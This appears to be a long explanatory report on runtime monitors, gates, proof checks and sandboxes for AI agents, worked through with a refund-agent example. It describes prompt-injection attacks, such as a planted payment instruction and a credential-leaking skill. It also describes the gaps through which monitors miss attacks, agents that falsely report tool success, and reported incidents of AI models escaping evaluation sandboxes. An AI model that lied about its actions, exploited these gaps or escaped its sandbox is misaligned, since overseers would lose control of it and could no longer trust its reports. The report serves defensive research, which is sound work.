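Such detectors are hard to test fairly because commercial safety classifiers have already seen most known kinds of failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifier on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about tool calls. They set every monitor to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then measured how many unfamiliar failures it caught. They also tested each monitor on harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

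| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The classifier caught 90.8% of failures of the kinds it had trained on, but its detection rate fell by more than half on unfamiliar kinds. Adding the detectors recovered only a little of that loss. If ten of the refund agent's 2,000 daily conversations went wrong in some new way, at these rates the classifier alone would catch about four and the best combination about five, with roughly 20 false alarms either way. These figures are for a model with 9 billion parameters, and larger models did better.

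The last row of the table shows that a developer can make the detector treat Swahili as familiar by adding only twenty harmless examples. Those examples provide no evidence about how well the agent works in Swahili, so a developer who adds them to stop the alarms removes the warning without testing the agent. The shop should add examples of a new language to its detector only after the agent has passed tests in that language.

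A shop could also set the detector to catch nearly everything and accept more false alarms. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns only from safe text. When set to catch 95% of harmful requests, it wrongly flagged about 16% of safe ones on a set of blunt attacks and between 45% and 88% on subtler sets. At 2,000 requests a day, that would mean more than 300 false alarms on the blunt set and up to 1,750 on the worst of the subtler ones. The detector's scores barely varied across 14 languages, including Portuguese, but the safe texts in that comparison came from the general collection used to build the detector, so the result doesn't show how many harmless Portuguese messages it would flag.

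Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must deviate from ordinary language to exploit a model. Their results fit this for blunt attacks but much less well for subtle ones, and fraud need not deviate at all. A thief using a stolen account can write "My parcel never arrived, please refund the $140", exactly as an honest customer would. The two cases differ in whether the parcel arrived, which no measure of the text can reveal. Similarly, in Feng and colleagues' hardest cases, an agent falsely reported that a tool call had worked. Almost every word matched an honest report, and every monitor they tested caught less than 20% of these lies. An attacker who knows the tested conditions can also deliberately stay within them. Detectors are therefore better at finding honest customers with unusual problems than careful thieves.

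### Four requests to the refund agent

Suppose four customers write to the shop. The first writes in English and asks for a $140 refund for a late parcel. The second asks for $350. The third writes in Portuguese and asks for $60. The fourth writes in English and asks for $120, but only after 70 messages, during which the story has changed twice and the customer has mentioned a manager's promise. The longest conversation in the tests had 12 messages.

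This example uses invented figures to estimate the burden of the gate's responses. Suppose that on an ordinary day, 80 requests exceed $200, 60 are in Portuguese, and 100 follow a conversation of more than 12 messages, with no request in more than one group. In each group, 90% of the requests are valid, and a reviewer needs five minutes per request.

| Request | Check that fails | Gate's response | Valid refunds delayed per day |
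|---|---|---|---|
| $140, English | None | Pay | 0 |
| $350, English | Amount (exact) | Send to a person | 72 |
| $60, Portuguese | Language (estimated) | Send to a Portuguese-speaking person | 54 |
| $120, English, 70 messages | Length, if the policy includes it | Start again with a fresh agent, or send to a person | 90 |

Together, the three rules would send 240 requests a day to reviewers, which is 20 hours of work. Of those requests, 216 come from customers who are owed the money. The rules would not delay the first request. But if the shop adds a statistical detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 18 of the 1,760 requests that meet every condition will also wait.

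The $350 request is the easiest to deal with. The gate can't be wrong about the amount, and the delays mostly end once the developers have tested refunds up to, say, $500.

For the Portuguese request, the gate needs a program that identifies languages, which is simpler than measuring unfamiliarity in general. The program will still make mistakes with messages that are short or mix languages. If it mislabels 1% of the other 1,940 requests, about 19 more customers will wait. The shop could translate the message and let the agent handle it in English, but nobody has tested the agent on machine translations either.

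A policy based on the original test record would approve payment for the fourth request, because the record doesn't cover conversation length. However, Lei and colleagues found that an HR assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B refused 69% of disguised off-topic questions, but only 3% immediately after it had answered one. A Mistral model's refusal rate fell from 93% to 29%. Similarly, an agent that has accepted one false claim may be more likely to accept the next. The gate could therefore pass the case to a fresh copy of the agent with only the order data and the customer's latest request. This removes the accumulated pressure and is closer to what the developers tested. It also removes anything true that the customer explained in the first 69 messages, so a person should review the case if the fresh copy refuses.

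### A simple controller as the fallback

Control engineers have a standard design for using a component that nobody can fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. For example, a neural network might fly a drone until the drone nears the edge of a safe region, when a short, well-tested program takes over and lands it. The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant called Black-Box Simplex, which would suit a rented language model because the monitor doesn't need access to the inside of the high-performance controller.

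The refund agent could have such a safe controller. A fixed program, without a language model, would pay if the delivery company had scanned the returned parcel, the amount didn't exceed the price paid, and nobody had already refunded the order. It would leave all other requests for a person. Because its checks don't depend on language or conversation length, the program could settle many of the 240 requests that the gate holds back. If 40% of them met its conditions, the reviewers' work would drop from 20 hours to 12.

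Few office tasks have such a simple substitute. No short program can finish writing a contract or repairing software, so the fallback usually has to be stopping the agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting such designs to language-model agents as an open question, because these agents fail by reasoning badly and ignoring procedures rather than through broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

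Stopping an agent partway through a task can do harm. If the refund agent stops after paying but before recording the payment, another agent may pay again. A coding agent might stop after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, or after deleting an old access key but before installing its replacement. Either could be worse than finishing or never starting. Bilal and colleagues make a similar point about computer networks, where changing from one sound group of settings to another can cause an outage.

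One remedy is to keep unfinished work where it can't affect anything. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a coding agent may read code, run tests and open a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but it may not merge or deploy the change. If the agent leaves its domain, someone can close the pull request and nothing else has to be undone.

For work on live systems, the agent can save a checkpoint before any destructive step. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) includes an incident-response agent whose monitor guards checkpoint creation and destructive repair as separate operations, and blocks the repair if its approval is missing or out of date. The evidence is four demonstration runs with a small model. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes returning an agent to the step where it went wrong instead of restarting the task, but in its experiments, general-purpose models struggled to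 recognize abnormal runs. Rollback can't recall an email or a bank transfer, and restoring a shared file may erase a colleague's later edits. The agent should therefore leave irreversible steps until last, and the gate should check the conditions for the whole task before the first step.

Whoever takes over also needs to know what the agent has already done, and the agent's account may be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success when they have failed. A detector for such reports can also be used outside the conditions it was tested in. When one was moved between airline and retail tasks, it reached an AUROC of only 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting, it reached 0.79 to 0.83. For the refund agent, the fallback program should ignore the agent's summary and read the payment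 system's log.

Hsu and colleagues consider the handover the riskiest part of having a person take over from an agent. They want tests to measure how long the person takes to respond and to gain competent control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime. A reviewer who opens a 70-message conversation at the end of a shift may need far longer than five minutes to understand it.

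The developers can test the fallback by interrupting the agent. If a refund takes five steps, they can run each of the 300 scenarios five times, stopping after a different step each time, for a total of 1,500 runs. After each run, they can check whether the customer's money and the shop's records still agree. The test record could list the steps after which the fallback worked. If the fallback failed after step three, the gate should make sure the agent can finish the task before allowing that step.

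## What can only be judged at the moment of action?

Checking every payment takes time and sometimes delays honest customers, so a shop with a good test record might want to stop checking. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that some kinds of evidence can never justify removing runtime checks. The argument concerns skills, tool descriptions and similar components, which agents often load from strangers.

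### Two skills with the same code

The paper's example is a skill that sends email. Its code always makes the same call, `send_email(body)`, and its written instructions specify how the model should compose the body. The instructions supply a fixed template in the safe version, but in the leaking version they direct the model to copy a credential, such as a password, from its context into the email.

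A reviewer could correctly prove for both versions that the code never reads a password, because the model puts the password into the email. Reading the instructions would help if they openly said "copy the password", but an attacker can word them less plainly. The reviewer is also relying on text that the attacker wrote and that the agent will later follow, which Li, Wang and colleagues call "trust inversion".

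Their safety standard covers every situation an attacker could create. It compares pairs of situations that differ only in the secret, and requires whatever leaves the agent through a given exit, such as the email tool, to be almost the same in both:

```
d(output with secret s0, output with secret s1) ≤ δ
```

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two cases. If δ is 0.01, changing the password can make any feature of the emails at most one percentage point more or less likely.

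For each exit, a gate either keeps checking the calls or stops checking them. The gate is sound if the standard holds for every component it might admit. Theorem 1 says that if the evidence gives a safe and a leaking variant the same judgment, a sound gate must keep checking both. It has two main conditions:

- **C1:** The evidence gives the same judgment to two variants with the same code, interface and exit, and one of them would be safe without checks.
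- **C2:** An attacker can create a situation in which the other variant, without checks, violates the standard.

The gate must also base its decision on that judgment alone and keep checking every other exit. Because the judgment is the same for both variants, the gate makes the same decision for both. If it stopped checking, the attacker could create the situation in C2, and the leaking variant would violate the standard. A sound gate therefore keeps checking the harmless variant too.

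The conclusion follows almost immediately from C1, so how widely it applies depends on how often C1 holds. When the evidence covers only code, C1 holds whenever the same code can come with either safe instructions or instructions that cause a leak. For a program that extracts facts from the instructions, C1 holds if an attacker can change what the instructions mean without changing what the program extracts.

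The same reasoning applies to test records. Suppose the refund agent loads a skill for writing apology emails, and a malicious version adds another customer's address whenever a message contains a certain code word. None of the 300 test scenarios contains that word, so the harmless and malicious versions get the same test record. A gate that uses only this record therefore has to keep checking the emails.

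Instead of requiring soundness, the shop could accept some average loss, as it does when it sets a refund limit. But an attacker who knows the code word could still get an address every time.

The theorem doesn't cover cases where the evidence distinguishes the variants. If a skill's code sent only fixed text, and no secret affected when or how often the model sent it, a proof about the code could justify removing the checks at that exit. Li, Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this. A reviewer who reliably recognized instructions that cause leaks would also avoid the problem, and the theorem doesn't cover trust based on a publisher's verified identity. Early review is still useful, since a gate can refuse a skill that fails it.

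### What exists just before a call

Immediately before a tool runs, a runtime check can use the actual arguments, a record of what the agent has already read, and the user's authenticated request, and it can still stop or change the call. A reviewer at installation has none of these. The attestation hub described earlier also decides at this point, by querying outside services about whether certain conditions hold. PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement) instead traces where the arguments came from and compares the call's effects with the user's request.

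Suppose a customer logs in and asks for a refund on a $140 order. The agent looks up the order and opens a parcel-tracking page, where a thief has hidden an instruction to send refunds to another account. The agent then proposes to pay $140 into the thief's account. PACE would handle this call in four phases:

1. Propose: PACE freezes the arguments and adds the call to a graph of the data and operations so far. One path in the graph runs from the tracking page to the account number and on to the payment.
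2. Cut and certify: the path check looks for routes from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, and the effect check compares the payment with the customer's request.
3. Enforce: PACE blocks, changes or allows the call before the tool runs.
4. Finalize: PACE records the outcome for use in later checks.

The path check looks for the cheapest set of links whose removal would separate the untrusted and secret data from the effect. It can't undo earlier calls, so it can cut only links that belong to the current one. That leaves two options:

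```
cost = min(cost of blocking the call,
           cost of cutting every argument that untrusted or secret data reach)
```

Cutting an argument is rarely possible, because the operator would have to guarantee that the replacement value reveals nothing about the original and that the call would have happened without it. In one benchmark, PACE proposed cuts for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, but it never ran a call with a rewritten argument. The search for secrets finds registered ones in plain text and in several common encodings, but misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments.

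The effect check starts from a capability, a permission that PACE derives from the authenticated request. The capability limits purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and it expires. Text from a web page or the model can't widen it. Every effect of the call must then meet nine conditions on matters such as authorization, confidentiality and whether the permission is still current. If the customer's request covers only a refund to the original card, a payment to the thief's account fails the check.

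A legitimate refund would pass the effect check but might fail the path check, because the $140 figure comes from the order lookup and PACE treats everything a tool returns as untrusted. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore describe two configurations. PACE-C, the certified configuration, does not restore calls that the path check blocked, and it rechecks any call it has changed. PACE-P can restore a blocked call if the effect check accepts it, and can apply certain predefined repairs without rechecking the result.

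All the experiments used PACE-P, so they didn't test the configuration that provides the full guarantee. For restored calls, PACE-P loses the guarantee that untrusted data can't reach the effect. It keeps a narrower guarantee that an irreversible or outward effect beyond what the user authorized can happen only through a predefined repair. Even this depends on assumptions, including that PACE has interpreted the request correctly and that the tools have no hidden effects.

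### How well PACE worked

Li, Wang and colleagues tested PACE-P on eight security benchmarks with three models: gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. They compared it with published defenses on 79 combinations of model and attack type. PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14, and had a higher rate than another defense in three. In one of those three, the agent completed none of the user's tasks under the defense with the lower rate.

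The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents that have tools such as email and banking by planting instructions in the data they read. The most effective type of attack on AgentDojo succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended gpt-5.6-luna and 8.1% of the time against PACE-P. Across the full benchmarks, PACE-P lowered the models' scores on legitimate tasks by less than three percentage points.

Another experiment switched the components on and off for the Qwen model, using a sample of 1,167 cases. The table shows the results for AgentDojo and for AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

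| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped the attacks mainly because it blocked almost everything. The effect check was nearly as secure and left the agent far more useful. PACE-C would probably block many legitimate calls, because it can't restore what the path check rejects. Even PACE-P halved the number of tasks completed in the AgentDyn sample, so the loss of less than three points on the full benchmarks doesn't hold for every set of tasks.

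Li, Wang and colleagues also ran a small adaptive search, in which a language model rewrote failed attacks after seeing how the agent and the defense had responded. The model had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 targets. It succeeded on 21 targets without a defense and on none with PACE-P, where the 95% upper limit on the success rate was 11.4%.

All 30 targets in the adaptive search required actions that the user's request did not authorize. Of the 629 combinations of task and attack that the team examined, 254 passed the authorization check because the attacker wanted something the request already allowed. The search covered none of these, although an attacker who knew about PACE would probably prefer them. The paper also doesn't report how much time PACE adds to each call.

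*APEX* (2026), a competing system, also derives a contract from the user's task before the agent reads anything untrusted. It checks that every argument in a proposed call follows from the contract. It doesn't label data as it moves through the model, because the labels can get lost when the model summarizes or combines information. *APEX* also plants unique decoy values in the data the agent reads. If a decoy appears in a proposed call, the agent has used information that the task didn't endorse. *APEX* held attack success at 0% on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth.

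### Checking the order of actions

PACE decides on one call at a time, though it tracks where data came from. A runtime monitor, software that checks an agent's actions against stated properties, can also apply rules about order and timing. *AgentLTL* (2026) illustrates the need for such rules with two runs that end in the same answer and can be told apart only by their sequence of calls. In one run, the agent searched for evidence and read a file before answering, while in the other it answered without looking anything up.

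Tuan and Sanyal's operational envelope checks each step separately, so it can apply a rule such as "approval before payment" only if the agent's state at the payment step includes the earlier approval.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One rule allows a transfer only to a payee who has already appeared in the account's records:

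```
□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))
```

The square means "at every point in the run", ∀p means "for every payee p", and the diamond means "at some point up to now". The table applies the rule to two runs that make the same three calls.

| Call | Honest run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Finds a supplier's invoice | Finds a planted message asking for money |
| `get_transactions` | Lists the supplier's account, which becomes a known payee | Lists the same history, without the attacker's account |
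| `send_money` | Pays the supplier, so the rule holds | Pays the attacker, so the monitor raises an alarm |

A rule that checked only the last call would need a list of approved accounts to tell these runs apart. The history must also be trustworthy, so a payee should count as known only if a lookup the agent actually made returned the account number.

Rules can also include time limits. For example, a rule might let an agent export data only within 24 hours of the owner's consent. If the owner consents at hour 0, an export at hour 12 is allowed, but one at hour 48 is a violation. If the owner consents again at hour 50, an export at hour 60 is allowed.

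### False alarms and missing approvals

Kekatos and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs, including 6,680 in which GPT-4o faced an AgentDojo attack. Five general rules required approval before any risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or sending data to someone else. At least one rule raised an alarm in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Suppose 10 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily requests were attacks. At these rates, the monitor would flag about seven of the attacks and 583 harmless requests. Reviewing all 590 alarms at five minutes each would take about 49 hours a day, and only about one alarm in 84 would be for an attack.

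Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules can select runs for human review but shouldn't block actions. They attribute much of the problem to the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user gives only one instruction, at the start, so nobody can approve anything later and the rules flag every risky action, legitimate or not. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations where the agent is supposed to ask before making changes, 52.5% of runs contained explicit permission before a change. The refund shop could similarly have its agent ask the customer to confirm the order, amount and card, and log the answer with its time and a reference to the payment.

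More specific rules also reduce false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule requiring approval for every financial action detected 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. The known-payee rule detected 70.0% of the attacks and flagged six of the harmless runs. Neither false-alarm rate is precise with only 25 harmless runs, but the improvement also appeared across other models. In 700 harmless banking runs, the known-payee rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the broader rule and added no new ones.

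An alarm also has to come in time. The five general rules raised one before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The early alarms typically came one call ahead. An alarm at the final call can still prevent harm if the tool waits for the monitor's decision. The wait should be short, since the monitoring software processed at least 52,000 events per second. However, the study replayed recordings, so it doesn't show what an agent would do after being blocked.

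Other systems are designed to intervene during a run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a monitor that adds each proposed call to the history and checks whether the extended history would still follow the rules. For example, it rejects a call that needs authentication if the agent hasn't authenticated yet. *MENTOR* (2026) also tells the agent which call it needs to make first. If the refund agent tried to pay before looking up the order, it could then correct the mistake without waiting for a person.

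### Proving conditions for each action

A typed action certificate is a proof, checked by software, that an action meets stated conditions. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, has the agent submit each action as a structured proposal. The proof checker Lean then verifies its precondition, which must hold before the action, and its postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For a refund, these might be:

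```
Before:  the customer has paid, and already refunded + amount ≤ price
Action:  refund(order, amount)
After:   already refunded has increased by amount
```

The certificates form a chain, in which each action starts from the state left by the previous one. If the agent refunds $100 on a $140 order, it can't refund another $100, because the total would exceed the price. The chain therefore covers some harmful sequences without a separate rule about which actions can follow which.

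In a pilot with file operations in a controlled environment, this approach blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions or similar operations. It fell far short of the pilot's 95% target because the declared conditions didn't cover all the unsafe actions. The conditions that needed extending could be identified from the log of missed attacks, which makes such gaps easier to fix. But a valid proof shows only that the declared conditions hold. The refund certificate above would allow a payment to a stranger's card, since neither condition covers the card.

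### Attesting to observed behavior

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that produces signed records of an agent's behavior while it runs. AEGIS protects agents on scientific computing clusters, where many users share machines and storage. It observes the agent's requests to the operating system, such as those to open a file, connect to a server or start a program. Every second, it signs a summary of these requests and sends it to a central verifier.

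The verifier compares the summary with a profile of permitted files, servers, tools, data volumes and data flows. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend it, or terminate it and revoke its credentials. An AEGIS summary shows what the agent did in the last second, which the refund agent's test record from November cannot show. AEGIS can also detect activity that never appears as a tool call, such as a compromised tool opening a file on its own.

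AEGIS detected all four types of attack in the experiments, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay occurred because the verifier receives a summary only once a second, and the attacks began halfway through that interval. Before detection, the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack, and 50 bytes is enough for a 16-digit card number. Shortening the interval to a tenth of a second cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds, but AEGIS still detected the attack only after the action had happened. AEGIS can therefore limit a large data theft, but the refund shop needs a different check to prevent a wrong payment.

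AEGIS raised no alarms during 42 harmless actions, but if those actions were independent and typical, that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. AEGIS also relies on an uncompromised operating system and an accurate profile. Li, Niu and colleagues recommend human review of profiles for high-risk work, because AEGIS doesn't flag anything the profile permits.

| Method | What it examines | When it acts | What it can miss |
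|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Origins of arguments, effects compared with the request | Before the call | Harm that the request allows |
| Sequence monitor | Order, timing and data of calls | Before the call, if the tool waits | Events that nobody logged |
| Action certificate | Declared conditions before and after an action | Before the call | Conditions that nobody declared |
| AEGIS | Files, connections, programs, data volumes | After the action | Anything the profile permits |

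### Harm spread over permitted steps

STAC presents 483 attack sequences built from steps that would each look acceptable alone, and reports success rates above 90%. Kekatos and colleagues used five general rules, which flagged the final harmful step in 71.8% of the sequences. Most misses involved actions that no rule covered, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. In one sequence, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted data, and the monitor treated the agent's own call as approval. An approval record should therefore identify the person who gave the approval.

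Gradual harm often depends on a total rather than the order of actions. If a thief uses ten accounts and one payment card to obtain ten refunds of $40, only the total looks suspicious. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, basic temporal logic can't add up numbers, so a limit on a rolling total or rate needs a richer language. Kekatos and colleagues used monitoring software that can count events over a period, and they demonstrated a rule against operating a device three times within six hours.

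The shop could limit the total refunded to one card in 30 days, across all accounts and conversations. A limit of $200 would stop the thief after five refunds. It would also stop a family that shares a card and returns several Christmas presents, so the shop should send requests over the limit to a person instead of denying them.

The steps may also involve several agents. One agent could save customer data in a shared folder, and another could read the file and send it out. To detect this, AEGIS compares agents' file activity and raises an alarm if one reads from a location where another recently wrote. Without this comparison, it missed the coordinated attack. But cooperating agents routinely share files, so the profile has to specify which exchanges are legitimate.

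The hardest cases are when every step is authorized but the content is harmful. In a collection of 571 agent records that included privacy leaks and bad advice, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. *APEX* doesn't claim to cover such cases either. It gives the example of a user who authorizes an agent to reply to an email using the earlier messages in the thread, one of which was written by an attacker. If the refund agent repeats a false phone number from such a thread, it has sent a permitted reply to a permitted recipient. To prevent this, the shop would need a rule for that task, such as allowing only phone numbers from its own contact list.

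## What does a sandbox add, and what does a record of it prove?

PACE and the sequence monitors examine tool calls, so they work only if the agent has no other way to act. Suppose the shop lets the refund agent run short scripts, for example to add up the items in a customer's spreadsheet. A script can open files and network connections without a tool call. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, restricts the script even if nobody anticipated what it would try.

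### Layers of isolation

Most forms of isolation restrict a program's access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or a connection.

| Layer | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File and network rules | Folders the agent can use, servers it can contact | What the agent sends to a permitted server |
| System-call filter | Kinds of request a program can make to the kernel | Bugs in the permitted kinds |
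| Container | Files and programs within reach | Bugs in the kernel, which all containers on a machine share |
| Substitute kernel | Direct contact with the real kernel | Bugs in the substitute |
| Virtual machine | Everything except a few virtual devices | Bugs in the software that runs the machine |
| Short-lived credentials | How long a stolen key works, and for what | Misuse before the key expires |

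Operators usually combine them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's OpenShell keeps the agent in a container, intercepts its network requests with a system-call filter, and restricts its file access with path rules. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a stricter design that gives each job its own small virtual machine without a network card. The virtual machine can communicate only through a few channels to the host computer, where a separate program decides on each connection and signs a record of it.

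Isolation achieves little if the agent holds a key that works from anywhere. In Tracekit Box, the virtual machine contains only a placeholder, and software on the host swaps in the real key for requests to specified servers. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a complementary rule that target systems reject any credential the gate didn't issue. If the refund shop's payment service followed this rule, a script that bypassed the gate could contact the service but couldn't pay anyone. A stolen token that covers one payment and expires after five minutes would also be useless the next day.

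None of these layers evaluates content. Ghosh's system controls which servers the agent can contact but not what data it sends them, and a permitted server may pass that data on.

### Where the gate has to sit

The conditions for a reliable check are much older than AI agents. The idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to protected data, goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a plan for US Air Force computers that people with different security clearances could share. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a US government security control that requires the monitor to be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

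A rule in the agent's prompt can't meet these requirements, because planted text can override it. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a check outside the model is enough only if it covers every path.

Approval prompts often fail the "always invoked" requirement. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, if the model requested several actions at once, the pause stopped one while another went ahead. The refund agent could request approval for a $600 refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. The email would go out even if the reviewer then refused the refund. This leak occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models, although on ordinary customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time. Khan's own gate, which sits outside the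 framework, blocked every violation as long as every action passed through it, and added about one millisecond per change.

A gate on tool calls receives only the actions that the agent declares. *Kairos* (2026) therefore puts the monitor at the boundary of the isolated environment, where it handles everything that enters or leaves. A single overlooked route can still let an agent get around the monitor. Ghosh cites a September 2026 case in which an OpenAI research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by a route that the sandbox's network filter didn't cover.

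Ghosh keeps the monitor out of the agent's virtual machine because hostile code there could shut it down or feed it false information. Abdollahi and colleagues also plan for an agent that takes over its own operating system. Their design, Airlock, runs the agent and its supervisor in separate, hardware-protected virtual machines, and all the agent's files and connections go through the supervisor's machine. As long as the supervisor's machine remains secure, an agent that fully controls its own machine can't change the policy, read the stored keys or alter the log.

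Keeping the monitor small is harder. Airlock's trusted part includes a Linux kernel, which is too large to verify completely. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, and automated tests with malformed input found nine faults in it, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong server while the signed record named the right one. Khan applied mathematical proof to a model of the gate's core, then compared the model with the actual program over 12 million operations and found no differences. This is strong evidence, but only for the core.

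### What isolation costs

Isolation adds little delay compared with the language model's response time. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor, a substitute kernel, added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. *AgentBound* (2025) reports a few hundred extra milliseconds when a sandboxed tool server starts and very little afterwards.

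Startup time is the main overhead for short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) describes containers and virtual machines as excessive for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds, and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds by using lighter kernel rules. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes startup 3 to 22 times faster by preparing a set of small snapshots with commonly needed software already loaded. The refund shop may not need either, because starting a fresh virtual machine for each of its 2,000 daily refunds, at 200 milliseconds each, would add less than seven minutes of waiting a day.

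Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock on 12 tasks, with six runs of each:

| Measure | One protected machine | Airlock | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% |
| Local work per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% |
| Each local tool call | 1.04 s | 1.28 s | 23% |

A tamper-proof log of the agent's operations added another 4% to the total task time, mainly because each new encrypted connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its log entry. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster under Airlock, so some of the differences are probably due to chance variation in what the agent did. The figures are also approximate because no commercial processor had the necessary features, so the team used a development board that imitates them in software.

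### Sandboxing as a decision

Developers use sandboxes for testing, but a gate can also choose one when the evidence is too weak for full permission. Suppose the refund agent finds a new skill for reading photographed receipts. The gate could respond according to the skill's record:

| Record for the skill | Gate's response |
|---|---|
| Valid, and covers this use | Run it with the agent's usual tools, and keep checking each payment |
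| None, or no attack tests | Run it in a virtual machine with one receipt, no network and no payment token |
| Revoked | Don't run it |

In the middle case, the skill can return the total on the receipt, and the gate can require a number within a plausible range. A malicious skill could still return a false total, but it couldn't send the receipt to anyone.

Tracekit Box handles a coding agent's work similarly. The agent edits a copy of the code, and the host applies the changes only after the signing program approves every file. Files that affect later runs, such as automation scripts, need explicit consent. If the agent tries to contact an unlisted server, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The signing program can pause or kill the virtual machine, but this may take up to 15 seconds because the host checks for these commands only at intervals.

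Sandboxing works better for files than for payments. *Kairos* distinguishes effects on stored data, which the system can prepare in a copy and later keep or discard, from effects on other people, which can't be undone once they leave the system. A sandbox can hold back a $600 refund, but it can't issue the refund to the customer as a trial.

### Configured and effective isolation

A signed record can list a sandbox's settings, and hardware attestation can show that a machine started with them, but neither is evidence that the isolation held.

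In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got out of a sandbox that should have isolated them from the internet and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox. A record marked "sandbox validated" would therefore have been accurate, but a gate that relied on it would have wrongly treated the models as isolated.

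OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not during these evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitoring.

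OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the changes since then. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Two independent layers restrict the code's network access, one in the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, and further controls should prevent a program from changing its own network limits. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all trial-and-error training and in all evaluations that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing tools to stop evaluations quickly across the company.

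OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly try to get past the controls to test whether they work. A probe is better evidence of effective isolation than a settings file. Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on Tracekit Box, including attempts to contact an unlisted server and to send a key in the wrong part of a request, and all 13 passed. But the checks were scripted, and nobody has yet tested the box with a capable agent told to escape. Anderson made the same point about teams hired to break into computers, arguing that if they fail, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown.

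A signed log of what crossed the boundary is useful too, but Ghosh warns that a valid log doesn't prove that the job was harmless. It can't even prove by itself that the job ran in a sandbox, because whoever controls the signing key could sign the same statements without running one. The log also covers only the known exits, so an agent that left by an unknown one could have the same log as an agent that stayed inside.

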